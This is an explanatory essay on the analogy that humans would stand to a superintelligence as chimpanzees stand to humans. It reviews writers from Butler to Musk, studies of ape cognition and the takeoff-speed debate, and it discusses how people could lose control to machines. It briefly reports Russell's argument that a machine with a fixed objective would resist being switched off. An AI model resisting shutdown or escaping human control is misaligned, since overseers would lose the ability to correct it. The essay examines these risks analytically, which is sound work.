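# Humans as a subordinate class under machine intelligence: the chimpanzee analogy and the comprehension gap

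## What does the comparison with chimpanzees claim?

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains, including mathematics, engineering, planning and persuasion. Nobody has built one. Writers have long used comparisons with animals to explore what would follow if somebody did, and a common one is that a superintelligence would stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees.

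People who use the chimpanzee analogy ask the reader to imagine living under machines' decisions as a wild chimpanzee in a national park lives under human ones. A legislature drew the park's boundary, a treaty bans the trade in captured infants, and a budget pays the rangers. A mining licence for the next valley may undo these protections. The chimpanzee can see a ranger, but it has no way of learning that a law put him there, or that laws exist at all, and it could not object if it did.

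Definitions of superintelligence agree that it must be broad but differ on how capable it must be. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute, in a petition to halt its development, describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, as CBS News reported in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026). Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, gave CBS an example that he thought would certainly count: a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together. A system that clearly beat the best physicist at physics, the best general at strategy, and the best human in nearly every other cognitive field would meet the petition's definition but might still be far less capable than Tegmark's cluster. Experts also disagree about how near superintelligence is. Tegmark thinks it is close, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa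 Fe Institute told CBS that present systems come nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. The chimpanzee analogy is about what would happen if superintelligence were built, so whether it holds doesn't depend on who is right about the timing.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would complete the work of a five-year doctorate in an afternoon. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, none of them necessarily better than a person's, that together far outperform any existing group. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, by which Bostrom meant that its thinking is at least as far above ours as ours is above that of elephants, dolphins and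 chimpanzees.

Only the last of these matches the chimpanzee analogy. A chimpanzee could not understand the mining licence by thinking faster or by working with more chimpanzees. People facing a speed or collective superintelligence could, given time, follow any single step of its work, but they would never catch up with the whole. They might well lose control of it, but they would lose much as a small firm loses to a large one, which is not how chimpanzees came to depend on us.

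### From horses and dogs to chimpanzees

The comparison is older than the computer. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species* appeared, a Christchurch newspaper published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" by Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that evolves quickly because people do the selecting, and he concluded that humans would in time become to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans. He thought domesticated humans might live more comfortably than wild ones, because machines would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them, and owners have reasons to look after useful animals. The letter nevertheless ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately. Butler was at least half joking, but he recognized that people could expect machines to treat them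 kindly and still object to being subordinate to them.

Butler did not explain how machines would get so far ahead in thinking, as opposed to strength or endurance. The British mathematician I. J. Good offered an explanation in 1965, in a passage that *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes at length. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The passage doesn't mention animals, but it matters to the analogy because it gives a reason to expect a large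 gap rather than a narrow lead.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that Good had not pursued the disturbing part of his idea. Such a machine would not be humankind's tool, he wrote, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". This is the modern form of the animal comparison, and Vinge used it to argue both that people would not stay in charge and that they cannot foresee what would follow such machines. He reported that science-fiction writers, who extrapolate for a living, had begun to find a point past which they could not imagine anything definite, and he compared the change to the one that separates humans from the lower animals. He also doubted that extinction was the worst outcome. "Think of the different ways we relate to animals," he suggested, and he imagined minds of roughly human ability doing narrow jobs inside larger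 ones.

Bostrom brought gorillas into the comparison, pointing out that their fate now depends more on what humans do than on what gorillas do. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the name "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines much more intelligent than they are. Russell noted that the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans millions of years ago, and that it is hard to believe gorillas would approve if they could understand what had happened. AI developers, unlike those apes, can choose whether to create something more intelligent than themselves.

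The version that has reached the most people lately comes from Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla and also develops AI. In October 2026 the podcast *The Builders* broadcast an interview that his biographer Walter Isaacson had recorded with him in August. According to the Chinese technology site 快科技, in *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), Musk said that he could hardly imagine humans controlling digital intelligence once there was a million times as much of it as biological intelligence. He argued that people could not expect something so far beyond them to obey, just as chimpanzees cannot give people orders. But he also said that humans generally don't bother to interfere with chimpanzees in the forest, so a superintelligent AI might have little interest in ruling us. The Colombian magazine Semana, in *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026), reproduced a post with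 some of his words in English, including "I hope the AI is nice to us."

Musk's comparison is odd in two ways. First, "a million times as much" describes a total quantity, and a million times as much chimpanzee thinking would still be chimpanzee thinking. The number fits Bostrom's collective form better than it fits the animal Musk chose to illustrate it. Second, in an earlier interview, which Axios covered in *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, Musk drew a harsher lesson from the same primates, that *Homo sapiens* grew much smarter than the others and pushed them into small habitats. Both descriptions are accurate, since people do not supervise chimpanzees' daily lives but have cleared a great deal of their forest, mostly without thinking about them. The hope that machines will leave us alone as we leave chimpanzees alone therefore rests on only part of how people have treated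 chimpanzees.

Musk returned to the subject in December 2026, in an interview with Liel Leibovitz of *Tablet* magazine. Leibovitz asked whether America would still matter once superintelligence made humans look like "small tribes of chimpanzees", and Musk answered that he wanted American values of free thought and expression built into AI, as Freedom Bunker reported in *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026). The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported two other remarks from the interview in *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026). Musk guessed that aliens might pass us by as a boat passes an island of chimpanzees, with one look and nothing to discuss. He also called humans a safety net for civilisation, because they have proved reliable on Earth and digital superintelligence has not. Chimpanzees are not a backup for human civilisation, so if people did have that role,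 their position would differ from the chimpanzee's in a way that could matter a good deal to how machines treated them.

In all these texts, the choice of animal implies a prediction about how people would live under machine intelligence. Horses and dogs are useful to their owners, who breed and feed them. Gorillas and chimpanzees are of little practical use to most people and survive where people leave them room. Other writers prefer ants, which builders pour concrete over without malice or even noticing them. Superior intelligence alone gives no reason to expect one of these three outcomes over the others.

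### The argument in numbered steps

Most people who draw the comparison leave the reasoning to the listener. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Humans decide the fate of chimpanzees, and chimpanzees have no say in it.
2. Humans are in that position because they are more intelligent than chimpanzees.
3. A superintelligence would exceed humans in intelligence by at least as much as humans exceed chimpanzees.
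4. A lead in intelligence of that size puts whoever has it in the same position over whoever lacks it.
5. So a superintelligence would decide the fate of humans, and humans would have no say in it.

The first premise is an observation that hardly anyone disputes. The second is a claim about causes. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, so strength doesn't explain human dominance. But "intelligence" here has to cover whatever produced farms, rifles and forestry ministries, and that may include more than individual thinking.

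The third premise does not follow from the definition of superintelligence. A system could be well ahead of the best humans across the board, as the definition requires, without being as far ahead of them as humans are of apes, and it is not obvious what unit would measure both distances. Good's argument about machines designing machines and Tegmark's cluster are attempts to justify the premise. Bostrom builds a gap of that size into his definition of quality superintelligence, which is reasonable for a definition but leaves open whether anything will ever satisfy it.

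The fourth premise extends the argument from the one known case to the new one. Without it, premises 1 to 3 describe apes, people and machines but do not establish who will govern whom. Speakers leave out this premise most often, probably because the picture of the helpless animal makes it feel unnecessary.

The argument also requires "intelligence" to mean the same thing in every premise. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (Brock, 2026) collects several current meanings. The AI researcher François Chollet proposes the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Bostrom, in a paper on machine motivation, means roughly the capacity to find effective means to an end. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by performance at most economically valuable work. Each meaning makes a different part of the argument doubtful. On Bostrom's meaning, the fourth premise is fairly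 plausible, since being good at finding means to ends is close to being good at getting one's way, but it is open to question whether superior means-end reasoning in individuals gave humans power over chimpanzees. On Chollet's meaning, a machine could beat every expert at every familiar task after enormous training and still learn new tasks less efficiently than a child, so the third premise might fail for a system that looked superhuman in daily use. On the charter's meaning, the comparison hardly applies, because chimpanzees do no economically valuable work.

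### Power, comprehension and standing

The five steps lead to a conclusion about power. People usually infer more than that from the chimpanzee comparison, because a chimpanzee is worse off than a human in several ways, three of which need to be distinguished.

The claim about power is that we would be subordinate to machines, meaning that they would decide what happens to us and we could neither overrule them nor hold them to account. The claim about comprehension is that we could not follow what the machines were doing or why. The comprehension gap is the difference between what a more capable mind does and what a less capable one can understand of it. The claim about standing is that our interests would weigh less than the machines' own when the two conflicted.

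A difference in power doesn't require a difference in understanding or moral status. People under military occupation have no say in who governs them, but they understand the governor's orders, and often his motives, and they are his moral equals. A machine government could similarly publish and explain every decree while people had no way to do anything about it.

A comprehension gap makes control harder to use well, but it does not by itself take control away. Harry Truman could not have followed the physics behind the atomic bomb in 1945, yet he decided whether to use it. Those who understood the weapon had very little influence over it. Leo Szilard, who was one of them, gathered the signatures of some seventy fellow scientists that July for a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, and it made no difference. Patients exercise the same sort of authority on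 a smaller scale when they refuse an operation whose rationale they don't understand.

A person can lack both power and comprehension without losing standing. When Louis XIV became king of France at the age of four, other people made every decision about him and the realm, and he could have followed few of them, yet nobody in France ranked higher. Conversely, if machines had much richer experiences than ours and could suffer more, some moral theories would give their interests greater weight than ours, even if people understood the machines thoroughly and could switch them off at will. Russell quotes a related remark by Alan Turing in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). Turing said that even if we kept thinking machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, we should as a species "feel greatly humbled". Feeling humbled is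 a matter of self-regard, though, and a person can feel humbled by a cleverer colleague without concluding that his own pain matters less.

That last step, from less intelligent to less important, is the weakest part of the comparison. Most people believe that a newborn matters as much as a professor, though it is far less intelligent. They may be inconsistent in giving chimpanzees so little weight, but that would be a reason to treat chimpanzees better, not a reason to think humans would deserve the same treatment. Brock adds that we can't tell from a system's task performance or learning efficiency whether it experiences anything or has interests of its own. A machine without experience might run the world in ways nobody understands and still have no claim to moral concern. Whether it would treat people as though they mattered less is a separate question about its aims.

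The three claims also leave open how well people would live. Butler's domesticated humans are comfortable. In the best future Vinge could ask for, people who remain unaltered would be subordinate without knowing it, treated so kindly that they may even seem to be the masters of godlike slaves.

### What an analogy can and cannot establish

Brock wrote his essay out of irritation with podcast guests who introduce superintelligence through comparisons with animals. His example is a 2015 radio interview in which Bostrom said that intelligence accounts for our power over other animals, and that machines more intelligent than humans could likewise be very powerful relative to us. Brock objects that the gorilla comparison conveys helplessness without establishing which capacities would give a machine such power over people. Establishing that requires saying what the machine can accomplish and how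 that would give it power over people who may resist. He also complains that speakers slide from "better at a task" to "generally smarter" to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing", using one comparative adjective to make several different claims.

This seems right as a criticism of the image on its own, and it applies directly to the fourth premise. It has less force against writers who open with the image and then supply the missing part. Russell, for example, argues independently of the image that a machine pursuing a fixed objective will resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. One may doubt that explanation, but it is the kind Brock asks for.

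Russell also uses chimpanzees to answer Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who had argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because we allow it. The analogy works well here because Kelly's argument implies that there is nothing to worry about if intelligence has no single scale, and one counterexample is enough to refute such a general claim. Chimpanzees show that a species can lose control of its future to another species that it outperforms on some mental tests.

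The comparison with chimpanzees does not show which of the other tests mattered. Humans and chimpanzees differ in language, teaching, inherited tools and population (some eight billion against a few hundred thousand), and all these differences developed together. With a single case, we cannot hold the rest constant to isolate the effect of intelligence. For the same reason, the analogy cannot yield a probability. It does little more than make the outcome in step 5 conceivable to someone who had thought it absurd.

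The two cases also differ, as everyone who uses the analogy knows, because chimpanzees did not design humans. They wrote no specification, ran no tests and could not have decided to wait. Vinge, though pessimistic, stressed that "we are the initiators", free to set the initial conditions. He thought people could use this freedom to make the outcome less harmful, though it might not be clear how. He had less faith in rules built into the machine, because rules strict enough to work would also make it less able, and competitors would build a more capable one. He may be right, but that argument is about competition among people and does not depend on the comparison with chimpanzees.

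The second premise can only be examined by looking at the apes. An adult human alone in a chimpanzee community's territory, without tools, would not be in charge there, despite having the same kind of brain as the people who drew the park's boundary.

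## What separates humans from chimpanzees?

If intelligence explains human dominance but gives a person alone in the forest no power, its advantage must come mostly from people acting together, or over a very long time. Psychologists have given apes and humans the same tests to find out where the difference lies, and on some of them young children do no better than the apes.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

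Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in an Indonesian care centre and 105 German children aged two and a half. They were testing two hypotheses. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should do better by about the same margin on every task. If humans instead evolved special skills for learning from one another, the children should do better on social tasks and about as well as the apes on physical ones. The researchers chose children of that age because writing, arithmetic and school had not yet had much effect on them.

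The physical tasks involved things like tracking food as an experimenter moved it around, judging which of two quantities was larger, and reaching a reward with a stick. In the social tasks the subjects had to follow someone's gaze, take a hint about where food was hidden, or copy a solution that they had just watched. These are some of the scores, as percentages of correct responses:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
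|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Judging whether a tool will work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Pointing to ask for a reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |

The gap is by far the widest in the last row. A toddler who watches someone solve a simple but unobvious problem can usually solve it too, but a chimpanzee usually can't.

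Herrmann and colleagues took the results as strong support for the second hypothesis, but noted that the children also beat the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about physical causes, all except the one with the stick. So humans might be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's goals. That would be a broader ability than a talent for copying, and it would bring the result closer to the general-intelligence hypothesis.

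The chimpanzees in the study were ten years old on average, so the tie on physical tasks was between nearly grown apes and toddlers. The study shows what humans can do early in life, but it cannot show how much of the later difference comes from culture and how much from years of further brain development, because nobody can raise a group of children without culture. The children had also been talking for about a year, which probably helped them with some of the social tasks.

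Results from lemurs give another reason not to read the scores as a ranking of species. In *The lemur baseline*, other researchers gave lemurs the same tests. The lemurs matched apes and monkeys on the social tasks overall, even though a chimpanzee's brain is more than two hundred times the size of a mouse lemur's. The apes did better at keeping track of objects in space, but the study found no clear-cut link between brain size and cognitive skill. The tests measure little or none of what put humans in charge of other species.

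### The puzzle box

Learning from a demonstration helps an individual child, but it changes what a species can do only if learners improve on what they learned and pass it on, so that techniques build up beyond what anyone could have invented alone. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture. *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) describes an attempt to observe it.

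Their puzzle box had three stages, each building on the one before. Pushing a door sideways uncovered a chute with a poor reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide to the best one. The apes and monkeys got carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children got larger and more attractive stickers at each stage. The researchers gave the box to whole groups, so that the rest could see anyone who made progress.

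Four groups of chimpanzees each had a three-stage puzzle box for thirty hours. Of the 33 animals, one reached the third stage and four more reached the second. Two capuchin monkeys reached the second stage in 53 hours, and none reached the third. Eight nursery groups, with 35 three- and four-year-olds in total, had two and a half hours, and 15 of the children reached the third stage. In a further experiment, the researchers trained one female in each of four more chimpanzee groups to work all three stages, but this did not help the others much.

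The children treated the box as a shared project. Dean and colleagues counted 23 occasions on which a child taught another, always in words ("push that button there"), and 215 on which a child gave away a sticker they had just won. They saw no chimpanzee or capuchin teach another or voluntarily give away food. Chimpanzee mothers took food from their offspring more often than their offspring took it from them. All 15 children who reached the third stage had been taught, received gifts, or mostly copied what they saw others do. None of these applied to seven of the eight children who made no progress.

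The researchers also checked other explanations for the chimpanzees' failure, such as dominant animals monopolizing the box, or animals settling for carrot when they could have had grapes. Neither explanation fitted. Some chimpanzees poked stalks through the smelling holes to fish for food, and they always went for the best food available. They wanted the grapes but did not work out, or learn from others, how to get them.

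Two criticisms limit what we can conclude from Dean and colleagues' experiment. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* points out that they never gave the box to children one at a time, so we don't know whether a child could have reached the third stage alone. If so, the experiment shows children helping each other with something they could have done anyway. The primatologist Victoria Horner, in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, accepted that humans are much better at cumulative culture but did not think the data showed that chimpanzees lack it altogether. Both criticisms seem fair, but neither changes the clearest finding, that small children, unlike chimpanzees, spontaneously explain things to each other.

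### Ayumu's memory

On one test, a chimpanzee appeared to beat adult humans. For *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa taught six chimpanzees at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. They then flashed five numerals in scattered positions, covered them with white squares after a fraction of a second, and had the subject touch the squares in numerical order. The shortest exposure, 210 milliseconds, is too brief for the subject to look around the screen. Nine university students got worse as the exposure shortened, but a young male chimpanzee called Ayumu did not. At 210 milliseconds he was right about 79% of the time, and none of the students scored close to that.

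But the students had never done the task before, whereas Ayumu had practised for many sessions. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice, and they matched him. The economist Jason Collins, in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, a correction to his earlier write-up of the original result, adds that Cook and Wilson later trained two students until they did better than Ayumu. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed the wider evidence and estimated that a chimpanzee can hold about two items in mind, roughly the level of a child of four or five, while an adult human can hold about seven.

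People on both sides of the argument about machines still use the original claim, including Russell in his reply to Kelly and critics of the chimpanzee analogy. Russell's reply still works if chimpanzees beat people on some other mental test, and they may. In *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion of the analogy, a commenter citing the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich reports that chimpanzees do better than people at games in which the best strategy is to be unpredictable.

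### A larger brain of the same kind

Human brains are roughly three times the size of other great apes' brains. The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, which *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* compares with estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

The widely used figure of 86 billion neurons for the human brain comes from the brains of only four men, according to *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2025). The only other count Goriely could find, from five elderly women, averaged 67 billion, and the nine brains together ranged from about 62 to 95 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group made the count in women, defends the usual number in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The dispute hardly affects the comparison with chimpanzees, because humans have between two and three and a half times as many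 neurons across that range, if the chimpanzee estimate is right.

Total neuron counts can mislead. Elephants have about 250 billion neurons, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. *The elephant brain in numbers* counts only 5.6 billion in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that supports planning and reasoning. A chimpanzee's cortex has an estimated 8 billion. Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as the other great apes, according to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, and the layers of the cortex are arranged in the same way. The front of the brain, which people often credit with human foresight, holds about 8% of cortical neurons in humans and other primates alike, according to *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016).

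By these counts, the human brain is an ape brain with much more of the same material and no obvious new part. However, we can learn little from cell counts about how the cells are connected.

### What recent work on apes has added

Research published since 2024 suggests that apes are more capable than the puzzle box indicated. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) taught some chimpanzees a skill that chimpanzees had not discovered for themselves, and others then acquired it by social learning. Culture can accumulate only if members of a species can learn from each other what they could not have invented alone, and chimpanzees apparently can.

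Chimpanzees seldom give up a technique that works for a better one they see others use. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes experiments in which chimpanzees learned a laborious way of opening a box and then watched a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched at first, but most did once the researchers made the old method much less efficient. They were therefore able to learn the better technique, but had stuck with the one that worked.

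Field evidence supports this. The primatologist Christophe Boesch argued from more than thirty years of observation that wild chimpanzees' more elaborate techniques, such as extracting honey from underground nests, must have built up in steps. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* notes that he inferred this history and that nobody has documented it. Archaeologists have documented that chimpanzees were cracking nuts with stone hammers over 4,000 years ago, according to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*. *Parsimony, homology and the continuity of stone tool use* reports that the practice still seems to be almost confined to western chimpanzees. Over the same four thousand years, humans went from bronze to microchips, and both spread across the world.

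The case for something like grammar in ape calls is more contested. In 2025 Berthet and colleagues argued in *Science* that wild bonobos combine calls compositionally, meaning that the meaning of a combination depends on the meanings of its parts. *Structure without semantics* re-examines their data on 735 calls, with notes on 336 features of the circumstances, and finds no evidence of this. Only 170 of the observations were combinations, defined as two calls within two seconds. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* describes a simpler explanation for a similar claim about birds. An alarm followed by a summons may bring others to mob a predator simply because they hear two messages from the same place. Chimpanzees do produce many different sequences of two to four calls, but *Utterance evolution* acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how far the sequences differ in meaning.

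Researchers have also begun to test whether apes revise their beliefs sensibly when given new evidence. One task uses four cups in two pairs, with one piece of food in each pair. The experimenter opens one cup. If it is empty, its partner must hold food, and the ape should choose the partner. If it contains food, its partner must be empty, and the ape should choose from the other pair. An ape choosing at random among the three closed cups would choose from the other pair two times in three. In an earlier study by Engelmann and colleagues, chimpanzees did so 52% of the time when the open cup was empty and 85% when it held food. Both figures differ from chance in the right direction, but the chimpanzees were far from certain. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* reports a weaker effect in a mixed group of great apes, who chose from the other pair 60% of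 the time when the open cup was empty and 69% when it held food. It found no effect among its chimpanzees.

If these findings hold up, they somewhat narrow the gap between individual human and chimpanzee minds, but they do little to narrow the gap in what the two species have accumulated. They also don't favour either side in the dispute about how humans got ahead, because a smaller difference between the brains makes it more remarkable that one of them led to cities.

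### A better brain or a longer inheritance

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full-time on the dangers of superintelligence, debated the economist Robin Hanson on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection, a slow and blind process, made fairly modest changes to an ape's brain over a few million years, and that these were enough to produce a creature that walked on the Moon. He inferred that improvements to a mind do not run into sharply diminishing returns anywhere near the human level. An AI able to improve its own design might therefore go from unimpressive to overwhelming in a short time, perhaps within a single project.

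Hanson read the same history differently. He thought the ability to share innovations set humans apart, and that human power grew as many small improvements spread among many people. He expected machine intelligence to advance in much the same way, across many firms that trade with and copy each other, with no single project leaving the rest of the world behind.

The argument resumed in 2017, when François Chollet published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion was implausible. He wrote that a brain on its own achieves little and that most of what we call human intelligence resides in civilisation. Yudkowsky's reply repeatedly cited chimpanzees. The comparison is awkward for Chollet because chimpanzees have also had access to civilisation but have not absorbed it as children do, so that ability must depend on something in the child. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella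 Kellogg took a young chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and for nine months treated her the same way as their infant son Donald. She was ahead of him on some early tests, but she never learned to speak, and Donald began imitating her food calls.

*The Secret of Our Success* (Henrich, 2015) collects cases that individual intelligence alone cannot explain. In the 1840s John Franklin's expedition became trapped in the Canadian Arctic with 129 men, two well-equipped ships and some of the best technology in the world. All of them died, in a region where Inuit families had raised children for centuries. The sailors were as intelligent as anyone, but they lacked local knowledge about seals, snow and clothing that no individual could have worked out in time. Such knowledge can also be lost. In the early nineteenth century an epidemic among the Inuit of northwest Greenland killed many of the older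 people who knew how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors were no less intelligent than before, but they went without both for decades, until migrants from Baffin Island taught them again.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding applies this kind of evidence to machines. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* argues that humans differ from chimpanzees in having any cumulative technology at all, and that a species can go from none to some only once. Vinding makes a parallel claim about abstract understanding. Humans already store knowledge outside their heads and harvest energy on a vast scale, so a machine could do more of both but could not repeat the original leap. He adds that most of that leap separates early humans from modern ones, who have much the same brains. If so, one machine with a better brain should not be expected to do alone what took human brains, books and trade thousands of years, and he considers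 a sudden takeoff by a single system unlikely.

The timing supports him up to a point. Our species is some 300,000 years old, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago. A participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes the writer David Chapman, who goes further and claims that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. That seems too strong. Before farming, people had already reached Australia and the Americas with fire, boats and sewn clothes, while chimpanzees had stayed in tropical Africa.

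The opening post of that discussion makes a simpler objection to Yudkowsky's use of the case. If superior intelligence generally brought dominance, we should see it in other pairs of animals. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards and share forests with them, yet they don't control leopards, and leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. The author suspects that humans crossed some qualitative divide, and considers it an open question whether another lies between us and machines.

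In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a different reason for distrusting the precedent. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival, and a talent for science would have been of little use to them. Evolution may therefore have passed over large, easy improvements in that talent until circumstances began to reward them, at which point progress looked explosive. AI developers, by contrast, try to make each system as useful as they can, so they should make the easy improvements as they go, and the world should see fairly powerful systems before overwhelmingly powerful ones. Christiano still expected rapid change. By "slow takeoff" he meant that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

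Christiano's argument depends on developers already rewarding whatever ability turns out to matter. If they were optimising for something else, as evolution was, they could produce a similar jump by accident.

### How a small difference could matter so much

The two explanations conflict less than the disagreement between their proponents suggests, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each generation of an ape species loses 10% of its techniques because the young copy imperfectly, and adds 8% by improving on the rest. The stock shrinks by 2% a generation until only the techniques that individuals can rediscover for themselves are left. If a modest change in the brain makes the young better learners and cuts the loss to 6%, the stock instead grows by 2% a generation. After 500 generations, roughly the time since farming began, it is about 20,000 times as large.

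The numbers are invented, and real knowledge doesn't grow so smoothly. But in a process like this, a small improvement in the brain can have an enormous effect, as Yudkowsky said, even though nearly all the power comes from accumulation, as Henrich and Vinding said. The improved ape would not look much cleverer than its cousins at birth or for a long time afterwards.

The same arithmetic supports Vinding's claim that a species can go from losing knowledge to accumulating it only once, and that humans have already done so. But his argument leaves out that the speed of growth after that point isn't fixed. A population of machines that gained and lost knowledge at the human rates above, but whose generations lasted a week, would go through 500 generations in less than ten years. Vinding calls further progress merely quantitative, and in one sense it would be, but a twenty-thousandfold difference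 in knowledge would still put humans at a great disadvantage.

Machines would probably not do that in practice, because many discoveries have to wait for a crop to ripen or a factory to be built. How much such delays would slow them depends more on the world than on minds, and evolutionary history provides little evidence about it.

### One machine and a whole civilisation

Commenters in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* give two reasons why machines might accumulate knowledge faster than people. First, AI systems start out having already absorbed human culture, because they are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Second, they can copy what they learn. A human expert takes twenty or thirty years to train, and the next one has to start from the beginning, whereas a trained system can be duplicated in minutes.

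Another participant points out that the first advantage owes much to humans. Someone with today's hardware and code in 1950 could not have got much out of them, because there was no internet for the system to learn from. A machine that has absorbed human culture has caught up with it. To go further, the machine must add something new and pass it on.

A machine might be clearly better than any one person at every kind of thinking, but not better than all people together. If Yudkowsky's explanation is right, its lead over individuals is what matters, and a modest lead might be enough to put humans in the chimpanzees' position, particularly if the machine could use that lead to extend it. Our numbers would give us little protection, since the apes' numbers did not protect them. But human communities can combine what their members know, unlike chimpanzee communities, so the machine would have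 to outperform much more than the smartest individual.

If the cultural explanation is right, a single such machine would be in the position of a brilliant newcomer. It would have the same recorded knowledge as its opponents, and it would still need laboratories, suppliers and time. This is reassuring only about a single machine. A hundred thousand copies that shared every discovery at once would be doing what made humans powerful, while losing much less knowledge than humans lose between teacher and pupil. They would resemble Bostrom's collective superintelligence, even if none of them were cleverer than a good engineer.

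Copies of one system might also share the same blind spots, which would make a hundred thousand of them less inventive than a hundred thousand different people. People could also keep learning from the machines' discoveries as long as they received them in a form they could use, whereas chimpanzees gained nothing from human science because they could not read it.

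## How much room is there above the human level?

Humans can end up in the position of chimpanzees only if machines can become much more intelligent than humans. The argument's third premise, that a superintelligence would exceed humans by at least as much as humans exceed chimpanzees, assumes that they can. Many people find the premise plausible because of a diagram Yudkowsky used in his lectures.

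### A line from mouse to Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky (2008) described drawing two lines to represent intelligence. The first runs from the village idiot to Einstein, which is how intelligence looks in everyday life because we deal only with other people. The second is the one he thought mattered for AI. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near its left end, and it continues a long way to the right.

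Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence*, quoting Yudkowsky's argument that an AI might seem to leap from stupidity to genius only because we treat the idiot and Einstein as the ends of the scale, when they are "nearly indistinguishable points on the scale of minds-in-general" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*). If Yudkowsky is right, an AI that reaches the level of an ordinary person will soon pass the cleverest person, and nothing suggests that it would stop there.

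In another essay, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky justified placing people so close together by arguing that all humans share one brain architecture and that members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much. This is a good argument about how brains are built, but it doesn't settle how much people differ in ability, since human and chimpanzee brains are also built alike and only humans have developed physics.

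Yudkowsky reported that one listener thought Einstein should be "way off on the right". A commenter on the essay, bob unwin9, partly defended that view. Einstein and the village idiot are close in quick, effortless thinking, since both learned their native language without lessons and both understand other people's motives. They may be further apart in deliberate reasoning, because the best reasoners use skills that their culture took a long time to develop.

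Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, objected to ranking intelligence along a single line, which he compared to the old ladder of nature, with fish below reptiles and reptiles below apes. Biologists gave up that ladder because every living species has been evolving for equally long, and Kelly thinks we should give up the ladder of intelligence too. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is poor at most other things. Kelly expects machines to be similarly uneven, far better than people at some kinds of thinking and worse at others. He expects no single machine to be better at everything, because engineers always have to trade one strength against another.

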